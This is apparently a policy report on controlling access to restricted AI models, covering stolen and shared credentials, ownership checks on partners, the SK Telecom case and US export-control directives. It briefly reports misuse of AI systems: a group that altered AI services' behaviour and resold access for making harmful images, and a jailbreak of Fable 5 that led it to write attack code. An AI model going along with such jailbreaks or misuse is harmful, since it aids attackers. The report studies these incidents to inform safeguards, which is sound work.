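Stealing a key is simpler than running a fake company, because the real customer has already passed the checks. The security company Sysdig described an early case in *LLMjacking* (2024). Intruders broke into a computer running outdated web software, took its cloud credentials and tested which of ten AI services they would open. They also used a reverse proxy, a server that relays other people's requests, which let them sell access to many buyers without revealing the stolen key. Sysdig estimated that the victim could be billed more than $46,000 a day, based on the most an attacker could spend rather than on an actual loss.

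Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, that gathered customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services. The group altered what the services would do, then resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued the group and named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

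Programmers sometimes write a key directly into their software and then publish the code, forgetting that the key is in it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025*, by the code-scanning company GitGuardian, reports 23.8 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. The total covers every type of secret, from database passwords to cloud keys, and only a small part of it concerns AI, so it doesn't measure how many partners have published a key to a restricted model. It does suggest that competent engineers often make this mistake, and partners in these programmes employ many engineers.

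A leaked key is less useful if the developer also checks where requests come from. OpenAI requires a list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, so a stranger who finds a key in public code can't use it from home. Other ways of tying a credential to a person or device restrict its use further. Intruders inside the partner's network are harder to stop because their requests come from an approved address.

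Thieves can also take credentials from a company that serves many customers. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that intruders had stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores records about a company's clients. The intruders used the tokens to enter those accounts and copy large volumes of data. Salesloft said the intruders were looking for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. Hurel and colleagues use this incident as their example of credential compromise.

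A Drift customer could have protected its own passwords perfectly and still lost data. This is the shared-vendor problem, since the same chatbot held tokens for all of its customers. One stolen credential can also lead to another. If a partner had kept a key to a restricted model in the stolen data, the thieves could have found it without knowing beforehand that the partner had one.

### Access left open after the work ends

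Contractors often keep their access after they leave or a project finishes. Real examples of this with AI models are hard to find, and the one RUSI gives is weak because it involves a carelessly stored document, not a login that kept working after a contract ended. RUSI cites a 2025 Business Insider report that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone online. The folder listed websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

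The Mythos case doesn't fit either. Hackread described the person who helped the group as currently employed by the contractor, so cancelling logins promptly when people leave would have made no difference.

Medical research shows more clearly how access lingers. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information* (2011) examined how clinical trial sites handled patients' data. Sites kept the data on shared drives, often protecting all the files with one password that everyone who needed them knew. Many had no set procedure for changing passwords when someone left, and staff generally stayed on the access list after the trial ended.

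An AI partner that uses contractors could easily leave a contractor's account active after the contractor moves on. The contractor's firm knows when its employee moves on, but the partner's administrator controls the seat, and the developer may know neither fact. Removing the seat isn't always enough, because any API key the contractor copied keeps working until the partner replaces it. Administrators have an understandable reason to delay, since replacing the key can break every program that uses it until someone updates them all.

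Access keys often seem to keep working long after they should have been revoked. Of the secrets GitGuardian found in public code in 2022, 70% still worked when it published its 2025 report, even though they had been visible to anyone for more than two years. A partner has even less reason to revoke a key that a former contractor copied without its knowledge.

### How often people share logins at work

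Most of the evidence on everyday login sharing comes from hospitals, where staff handle private records under strict rules and are usually in a hurry. *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim et al., 2017) reports a four-question online survey of medical staff. Of the 299 who answered, 220 (73.6%) had ever obtained a colleague's password. Only 171 estimated how often, and their average was 4.75 times. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had done it, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

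Hassidim and colleagues warned that strict rules on individual accounts could lead to sharing, because people who need a system for their job and can't get their own account in time borrow one. This is relevant to any developer that makes each affiliate apply separately. Requiring separate applications is sound, but if approval takes three months and a subsidiary's engineers have a deadline next week, some of them will ask a colleague at the parent company for a login.

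Interviewers hear less about login sharing. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021), most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, and the researchers never saw anyone do it. But five members of the hospital's support team said it happened. One physician could imagine a busy colleague taking a phone call about a patient's medicine and answering, "Just fix it, I'm busy". Those who explained why it would happen mostly mentioned a lack of time or having no computer nearby. None of them thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

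The two studies took place in different hospitals, so the gap between their results has several possible causes. One is that people are more willing to admit to breaking a rule on an online form than in a face-to-face interview. Developers that ask a partner's administrators whether anyone shares logins should expect answers closer to those from the interviews.

*Electronic prescription systems in Greece* (2024) surveyed health professionals about the country's online prescribing system, which about 80% considered secure. Some of the others said that unauthorised access was possible because employees inevitably learn one another's passwords. Because these comments came from people who already had doubts, we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, but they are consistent with the rest of the hospital evidence.

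The clinical trial study suggests that people shared passwords not only out of haste but also because each document could have only one, so everyone who needed the document had to know it. Similarly, several engineers on one project may use the same API key, which their employer would call normal work rather than password sharing. An outside contractor who joins the project for a month may also receive the key, without anyone thinking that they have broken a rule.

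The hospital survey's 73.6% is the share of respondents who had ever obtained a password, not the rate at which partners leak. Respondents' careers varied widely in length, so the survey gives no yearly rate. It also counted borrowers rather than lenders, and a few colleagues could have lent passwords to many of the 220. Because respondents chose to fill in an online form, the result is a poor basis for estimating the rate even among hospital staff in general.

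Most importantly, the medical staff in these studies borrowed passwords from other medical staff. The equivalent at a partner would often be one approved engineer using another's login, which makes the access records inaccurate but doesn't give an outsider access to the model. Only some sharing gives access to an outsider, such as an affiliate, a contractor or a friend, and none of these studies measured how much.

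Security teams may share logins less often than hospital staff, because they know the dangers better than most people and rarely have a patient waiting. But a login to a restricted model is much more attractive to outsiders than a login to a ward's records. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The AI cases don't provide the missing data. Anthropic's totals count only the accounts it caught in campaigns by outsiders, and it gives no number of honest accounts to compare them with. The Mythos leak is one case, and it became public because somebody told a reporter and gave a demonstration. A contractor who lends a login to one careful friend, or a spy who uses a stolen one sparingly, may never be noticed.

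To calculate a real rate, a developer would need to know how many people it had approved at its partners and how many others had used their access over the same period. Partners can supply the first number if they keep good records, but the second is much harder to get.

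## Checking a partner's owners, affiliates and foreign ties

Before a developer approves a partner, it can find out who owns the company, which other companies belong to the same group and where they all do business. This information shows who could most easily borrow a login and which governments could put pressure on the partner, though it doesn't reveal whether a login has been borrowed. Most formal rules check for a majority owner, but in June 2026 South Korea's largest mobile carrier reportedly lost its access to Mythos over other kinds of ties.

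### How an ownership check works

The developer first needs to know exactly which legal entity will hold the account, because a large group can contain dozens of companies with nearly the same name. A registration number usually identifies the company within one country. For checks across borders, many companies have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell firms apart.

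The next check is on the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, often through other companies. Britain publishes a register of them, but it generally covers only people with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so an investor with 24% may not appear. Many countries disclose less. In 2022 the EU's top court struck down the rule that opened member states' registers to the general public, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. Registers also rely heavily on companies' own reports, so dishonest firms are much harder to trace.

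The developer then traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and back down to subsidiaries and sister companies. Listed groups usually name the main ones in their annual reports. Legal Entity Identifier records also name parents, but they count a company as a parent only if it includes the other in its accounts, so they can leave out an investor with a 40% stake. Joint ventures are easy to miss for a similar reason, because two companies may own half each and neither may count the venture as a subsidiary.

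Smaller investors can matter too, especially if they have a seat on the board, because directors see a company's plans and can influence its managers. US rules generally require anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake. But a private start-up can keep its list of investors confidential, and a venture fund might not reveal whose money it is investing. Many company registers name the directors but not the investors who nominated them.

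Suppliers are the hardest to find, because company registries don't record them. The Korean carrier LG Uplus, for example, uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its networks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. To learn this, a developer would have to ask the carrier about its suppliers, then compare the answers with a list such as the Pentagon's register of "Chinese military companies", which grew to nearly 200 names in June 2026. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) notes that being listed doesn't in itself stop US companies from dealing with a firm, so a match is only a reason to ask more questions.

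Even exporters with large legal departments struggle to trace who owns their partners. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Skadden urged clients to fix "ownership visibility gaps" before a new US ownership rule took effect again. A developer can fill some of these gaps by asking each applicant for a signed chart of its corporate group. It also needs to ask again later, because a partner that passes in June may have a new owner by September.

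### The 50 percent tests

Once a developer knows who owns a company, it needs a rule for deciding which owners are a problem. The best-known is the 50 percent rule of the US Treasury, which freezes the property of people and companies under sanctions. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if one or more sanctioned parties own at least half of it in total, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself isn't on any list. The rule counts ownership rather than control, so a sanctioned person who runs a company but owns only 10% of it doesn't trigger the rule.

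The Commerce Department copied this approach for export controls. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that generally can't receive certain US goods and technology without a licence. For years the restrictions didn't automatically apply to separate companies that a listed organisation owned, so it could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule also covered firms on a separate list of military end users, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains.

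The word "indirectly" does much of the work in these rules. Suppose a listed company, X, owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B:

1. X owns half of A, so the rule covers A.
2. A, which the rule now covers, owns half of B, so the rule covers B as well.

If X owns half of A and A owns half of B, X's economic share of B is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, the part of B's profits that would reach X if both companies paid out everything they earned. But the Affiliates Rule doesn't multiply the percentages. It also counts owners that are "unlisted entities" but face restrictions because of who owns them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The reasoning is that whoever controls A can cast all of A's votes in B, not just half of them. Owning exactly 50% doesn't always bring control, so the rule tends to cover too much.

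The table applies the same test to other arrangements.

| Arrangement | X's economic share of the last company | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| The same pattern, five companies deep | 3% | Yes |
| X owns 10% of B directly, and 50% of A, which owns 40% of B | 30% | Yes, because 10% and 40% add up to half |
| X owns 49% of A, which owns all of B | 49% | No |

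The rule can therefore cover a company in which X has a 3% interest and miss one in which it has 49%. Any fixed threshold will produce some odd results like these. The more serious problem is that everyone knows the threshold, so an owner with 50% can sell one percentage point to escape the rule and keep most of its influence.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China from using its services. Companies from those regions had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate, and that they might use Claude's answers to train rival models. The change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba,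 among others, according to the Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic's threshold is "more than 50%", so it would not cover A or B in the worked example if X were a Chinese company. Anthropic could still refuse them, since its policy also bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region. Anthropic also doesn't explain in the announcement how to count indirect stakes. If a Chinese company owns 60% of A and A owns 60% of B, the Treasury's method would cover B, but multiplying the percentages gives a 36% stake, which falls below the threshold. The Treasury's method makes more sense for a restricted model, because control over the people with logins matters more than a share of the profits.

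One large advantage of Anthropic's test is that it starts from a region instead of a list of names. As of June 2026, the United States had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, although officials had flagged them as security risks. A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026) reported that the list had not been updated since October, the longest gap in over a decade. An ownership rule built on that list would miss these companies' subsidiaries.

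A rule on AI chips that took effect in November 2026 uses a third approach, based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. It covers data centres that provide significant computing power to companies if either headquarters is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A headquarters test is easier to apply than adding up ownership percentages. It is less useful when several investors from one country each hold a minority stake, because none of them may count as the ultimate parent.

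### What happened to the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule was in force for less than six weeks. The White House agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so for all countries from 10 November 2025. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. When it issued the extension, BIS had not yet considered the public comments on the rule.

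On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 US organisations, also for two months, and linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The timing suggests that the future of the Affiliates Rule depends more on those talks than on how risky the subsidiaries are.

The delay could also weaken the rule if it comes back. In its *Letter to Trump Administration re Suspension of BIS Affiliates Rule*, the Office of Sen. Wyden complained that a year's suspension reopened the loophole and gave affiliates of listed firms time to restructure around the rule. The extension gives them two more months. An AI developer can already refuse access to a subsidiary of a listed company, whether or not the law requires it.

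### The SK Telecom case

On 4 June 2026, SK Telecom announced that it had joined Project Glasswing and would use Mythos to protect its networks. The Korea Internet & Security Agency was also a member, and DigitalToday reported that Samsung Electronics and the chipmaker SK hynix were said to have joined. SK Telecom and SK hynix both belong to SK Group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. SK Telecom had already invested in Anthropic, and its chief executive disclosed on 10 June that it had invested more, according to Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration*.

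By then the carrier's access was already at risk. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic had given the US government a list of 111 organisations, which the government approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had admitted about 50 more, and took several days to name them. (Together, these figures fall short of Anthropic's own total of about 200.) The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

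The Post didn't name the company, but Wired later identified it as SK Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports, citing Wired, that shortly after the June expansion the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and that Anthropic complied immediately.

The concern was reportedly about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other industries. SK Telecom itself does very little business in China. Its annual report showed about $1.9 million of Chinese revenue in 2024 and seven employees there.

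SK Telecom has an older connection to the Chinese state. In 2004 it set up a wireless joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned operator. Two years later it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It converted them into a stake of roughly 6.6%, which it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It kept an interest in UNISK and listed it at about $17 million in a 2025 filing with US regulators.

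SK Telecom denied the accusation, telling The Asia Business Daily after the Post's story that there was no basis for linking it with China. It later told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims in the foreign press "lack verified facts". Its two main rivals also denied being the company in question. KT said it had found no such issues in an internal review, and LG Uplus, the one with Huawei equipment, said it had never applied for Mythos.

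On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence users (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Accounts differ on how much SK Telecom contributed to the order. The Post's sources described the carrier as one reason officials had lost confidence in Anthropic. But Wired found that nobody had threatened export controls when the White House asked for the revocation, and that the order followed a separate dispute about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic evidently remained willing to work with SK Telecom, which it named among its local partners when it signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry on 17 June.

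### Why the ownership tests miss sister companies

On the public record, SK Telecom passes every test described above. No sanctioned or listed company is known to own half of it, Chinese companies don't own a majority of it, and both the carrier and SK Group have their headquarters in South Korea. SK Group's holding company owns well under half of SK Telecom's shares, so a strict 50% test wouldn't connect the carrier to the group.

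The tests cover a company's owners because owners can give orders, but the reported worry about SK Telecom concerned its sister companies. A sister company can't normally order the carrier to hand over a login, but it could still create a risk. Beijing could threaten the group's factories in China to get a favour from another part of the group. Companies in a group may also share offices, computer systems and security staff, and an engineer at a Chinese affiliate may know a colleague in Seoul who has access to the model.

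SK Group's companies share more than a name. After hackers stole data that could affect about 25 million SK Telecom customers in 2025, the group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, apologised publicly on the group's behalf (The Korea Times, 2025). That breach seems more relevant to onward leakage than a $17 million share of an old joint venture. An intruder in the carrier's network might steal a key to the model whoever owns the carrier, and no ownership test covers a company's security record. The breach also shows why a carrier with so many customers would want help finding its security flaws.

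SK hynix received Mythos access in the same expansion as SK Telecom and has far more at stake in China, including a large memory-chip plant in Wuxi. If the problem was SK Group's Chinese business, officials had more reason to worry about SK hynix, yet the reports describe no similar request to remove it. Officials may have judged that a phone network is a better target for spies than a chip factory, or they may have had intelligence about SK Telecom that they couldn't publish. They may also have simply reacted to one name on a list that already annoyed them. Outsiders can't tell which without the officials' evidence.

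A developer can use the group chart to decide what to ask an applicant. This is more workable than refusing any applicant whose group does business in China, which would exclude Apple and Microsoft, two of the original Glasswing partners. If the group has a Chinese affiliate, the developer could find out whether it shares a login system with the applicant, whether the same people run security for both, and how much of the group's income depends on Chinese officials' goodwill. If the only problem is a shared login system, the applicant can move the approved team to a separate one. Heavy dependence on China is harder to fix and might justify refusing access to the most permissive models.

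### Who decides that a tie disqualifies

Anthropic let SK Telecom into its early access programme, and the White House had it removed. Neither was neutral. Anthropic was taking investment from SK Telecom while vetting it, and wanted the programme to grow. The government has intelligence that no company can match, but it also has other interests. In the same month that it objected to SK Telecom's indirect ties to China, its own rule on direct subsidiaries of listed companies was suspended as part of a trade deal.

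Under a presidential order of June 2026, developers of the most capable models are expected to work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get access before anyone else outside government. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines the term. It adds that the law firm A&O Shearman noticed the lack of criteria and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of selection. If companies follow this sensible advice, lobbying could count for as much as security.

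On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department who in the administration decided whether access to Anthropic's models could return, and requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, allowing it to restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, which was the first official list. It named more than 100, all US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and everyone not on it stayed under export controls.

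In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The Next Web reported that one of CNBC's sources expected Gold Eagle to handle the reported government approval of partner lists. The administration finished a fuller framework on 1 August and showed it to a selected group of technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right then asked for it to be published. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

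Critics object to the secrecy more than to vetting itself. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to find out if it did.

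The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret, but it doesn't need to hide the whole framework. If it published every test, hostile owners could arrange their shareholdings to pass, a risk the Wyden letter raised about the Affiliates Rule. Publishing the evidence against a company could also expose an intelligence source. The government could keep that evidence classified but publish the kinds of tie it looks for and give a rejected company enough of an explanation to respond. SK Telecom could then have offered to sell its share of UNISK or to put the Mythos team on a separate network, instead of being left to deny an anonymous accusation in the newspapers.

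### What broad tests cost firms in allied countries

Large companies in South Korea, Japan and Germany often have factories, customers or joint ventures in China. A test that disqualifies any company with such a tie would exclude many of the organisations that most need to fix their software. It would also not affect American companies with similar ties if the approved list contains only US institutions, as it did in June.

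Allied governments noticed this quickly. Semafor reported that European officials and others were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. After the June shutdown, Japan's government began talking more to OpenAI and Google, according to a Nikkei report cited by The Asia Business Daily, but both companies are American, so this wouldn't free Japan from American decisions. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies and the institute exists to find dangers in such models.

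The November chip rule also favours American companies. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can qualify for an exclusion, so two neighbouring data centres in Singapore may face different rules because of where their parents are based. A US parent makes enforcement easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the data centre's customers are who they claim to be.

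Refusing access to allied firms also protects less than it used to, since an attacker can download GLM-5.3 instead. Companies everywhere run much of the same software and connect to the same networks, so an unpatched phone network in Seoul is also a problem for the American companies that use it.

Developers should still consider foreign ties. A majority owner from a country whose government can compel the owner's help is a good reason to refuse access to a restricted model, and Anthropic's 2025 rule sets roughly the right threshold for this. For weaker ties, the developer can usually do better by examining the particular connection than by refusing everyone who has one. That takes staff time, perhaps several days for a group as large as SK. A programme with hundreds of thousands of members would have to rely on automated searches of company registries, and honest firms in countries with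 poor registries would have the most trouble proving who owns them.

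## Restricting access by nationality

A nationality rule applies to the people who use an account, so checking who owns the company that holds it isn't enough. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone. The requirement extended an old idea in US export law, that a company can export technology without sending anything abroad.

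### The deemed-export rule

An American chip company that needs a licence to send a design to China also needs one to show that design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in its Texas office. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule, as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency".

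"Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing method. A release happens when a person learns that information, for example by reading a document or hearing an explanation. BIS, the export-control bureau, explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't a release.

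The rule depends on legal status as well as nationality:

| Person | How the rule treats a release to them |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Seattle on a work visa | Export to China |
| Chinese-born engineer in Seattle on a work visa, now a Canadian citizen | Export to Canada |
| Chinese citizen in Seattle with a US green card | Not an export, because permanent residents don't count as foreign |
| US citizen working in London | Ordinary export to Britain, because the technology leaves the country |

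Whether an export needs a licence then depends on the technology and the country.

Companies with foreign staff usually comply through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists what BIS looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. If someone still needs a licence, the company applies for one covering that person, attaches a résumé, and keeps them away from the controlled work until the government decides.

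Just Security suggests adapting these plans for AI developers' own employees. An ordinary plan records who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information on demand, so the developer would log prompts and answers instead. For most employees, the developer would check only their legal status and government watch lists. It would review foreign contacts more closely for people who query unreleased models, and most closely for the few who could copy weights or switch off safeguards. A partner could use the same approach for its Mythos users.

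### Whether using a model releases technology

An engineer who prompts a hosted model gets an answer but does not see the weights or the source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

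*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect the developer's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Some outputs might also qualify. If a model explains how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, the explanation may be "technology", and the user has clearly received it.

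Access is the hardest to fit into the law. A Harvard Law Review essay objects that a user who might one day obtain a controlled answer has only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Commerce could reply that enough answers let someone distil the model. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is strong legally but understates the practical risk. Reconstructing source code is slow, whereas Anthropic has accused several companies of distilling Claude with millions of automated requests.

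The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided this dispute in the November chip rule by attaching the licence requirement to the hardware itself. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that was never enforced and would have put the weights of some advanced models under export control.

### The directive of 12 June

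Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after releasing the two models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some of the people best placed to fix the problem that had prompted it lost access to the models.

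The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet the notice also applied to Canadians and Norwegians. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the notice had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

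Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is easy to believe of Fable 5, which anyone could buy. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at known organisations, so Anthropic might have been able to collect staff lists from them, though not in 90 minutes. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

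Both sides agreed that the dispute began with a jailbreak of Fable 5, which Amazon researchers had found. On the government's side, David Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

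Anthropic gave a very different account. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, but all eight other models Anthropic tried on that task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

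Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it named the models it tested, so other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Kessler's statement contains nothing they could check. Even if the government was right about the danger, a nationality rule was an odd remedy, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Commerce probably used export law because it was the fastest tool available.

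### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it also covered "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios reported. For those organisations, the government stopped asking about each person's nationality and relied on the employer instead. The letter mentioned only employees, so on a plain reading a foreign contractor at an approved company would still have needed a licence.

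*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that a further letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access after the legal restriction ended.

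Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published four:

- earlier government access to major new models and their safeguards, for testing before release
- fast reports to the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
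- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but stopped harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported.

None of these measures identifies foreign users. However, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer presumed was meant to comply with the directive. The data could be useful again if there is another such directive. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

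### Identity checks on individual users

A developer can check a user's nationality by asking for an identity document, such as a passport, and a selfie. The user photographs the passport, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the printed data or the chip. The user then takes a live picture or a short video, sometimes turning their head so that the software can tell a live face from a photograph. If the face matches the passport, the developer has good evidence that the passport's holder was present during the check.

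An ID check gives fairly strong evidence of identity but weaker evidence of legal status. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. A passport shows one citizenship, but its holder may have another, and a green-card holder with an Indian passport would look foreign unless the developer also asked for the green card. The check also doesn't show who uses the account later, since a contractor can pass it honestly and then lend someone else the login.

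The check reveals even less about a company's staff. If an administrator passes, the developer knows who the administrator is but nothing about the 40 engineers the administrator gives seats to. The developer could check all 40, but it would still need their employer to confirm that they work there and to report when they leave.

### What employers can attest

A developer could ask each partner to sign a statement, based on the staff records it already keeps, that only permitted people will use the model. In the United States, employers must check every new employee's right to work, and the form they use separates citizens and permanent residents from other workers. Relying on signed statements would be much quicker than examining thousands of passports, and the developer wouldn't have to store copies of them.

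Such a statement needs to name the people it covers and give the date, because staff change. It also needs to address contractors, whose documents another company usually holds. If the partner only repeats that company's assurance, the developer is again relying on transitive trust.

Even an honest employer can be wrong about its workers' nationality. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs with stolen American identities. The scheme deceived more than 300 companies. Their records would have listed these workers as American, so the companies could have signed a nationality statement in good faith.

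### Agents and products that call the model

An automated agent has no nationality, so a nationality rule has to apply to the people who use it. Suppose a partner's code scanner calls a restricted model every night and posts its findings on an internal dashboard. Nobody types a prompt, and the developer sees only the scanner's API key. Engineers in Bangalore who read the dashboard would receive the model's outputs without having an account. To comply with a rule like the June order, the partner would probably have to restrict access to the dashboard as well as the key.

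A company may not know which of its tools use the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers in June to look for indirect connections, such as coding tools that switch to the newest model automatically or outside vendors that still route requests to it. It also advised them to check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach the models through such tools.

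The partner's simplest option is to keep a restricted model out of shared products. It can give one small team a separate project and list every program that holds the project's key. This loses some of the benefit of automation, but a company can't honestly attest to the nationality of the people who read its scanner's reports unless it knows who they are.

### The case for a nationality rule

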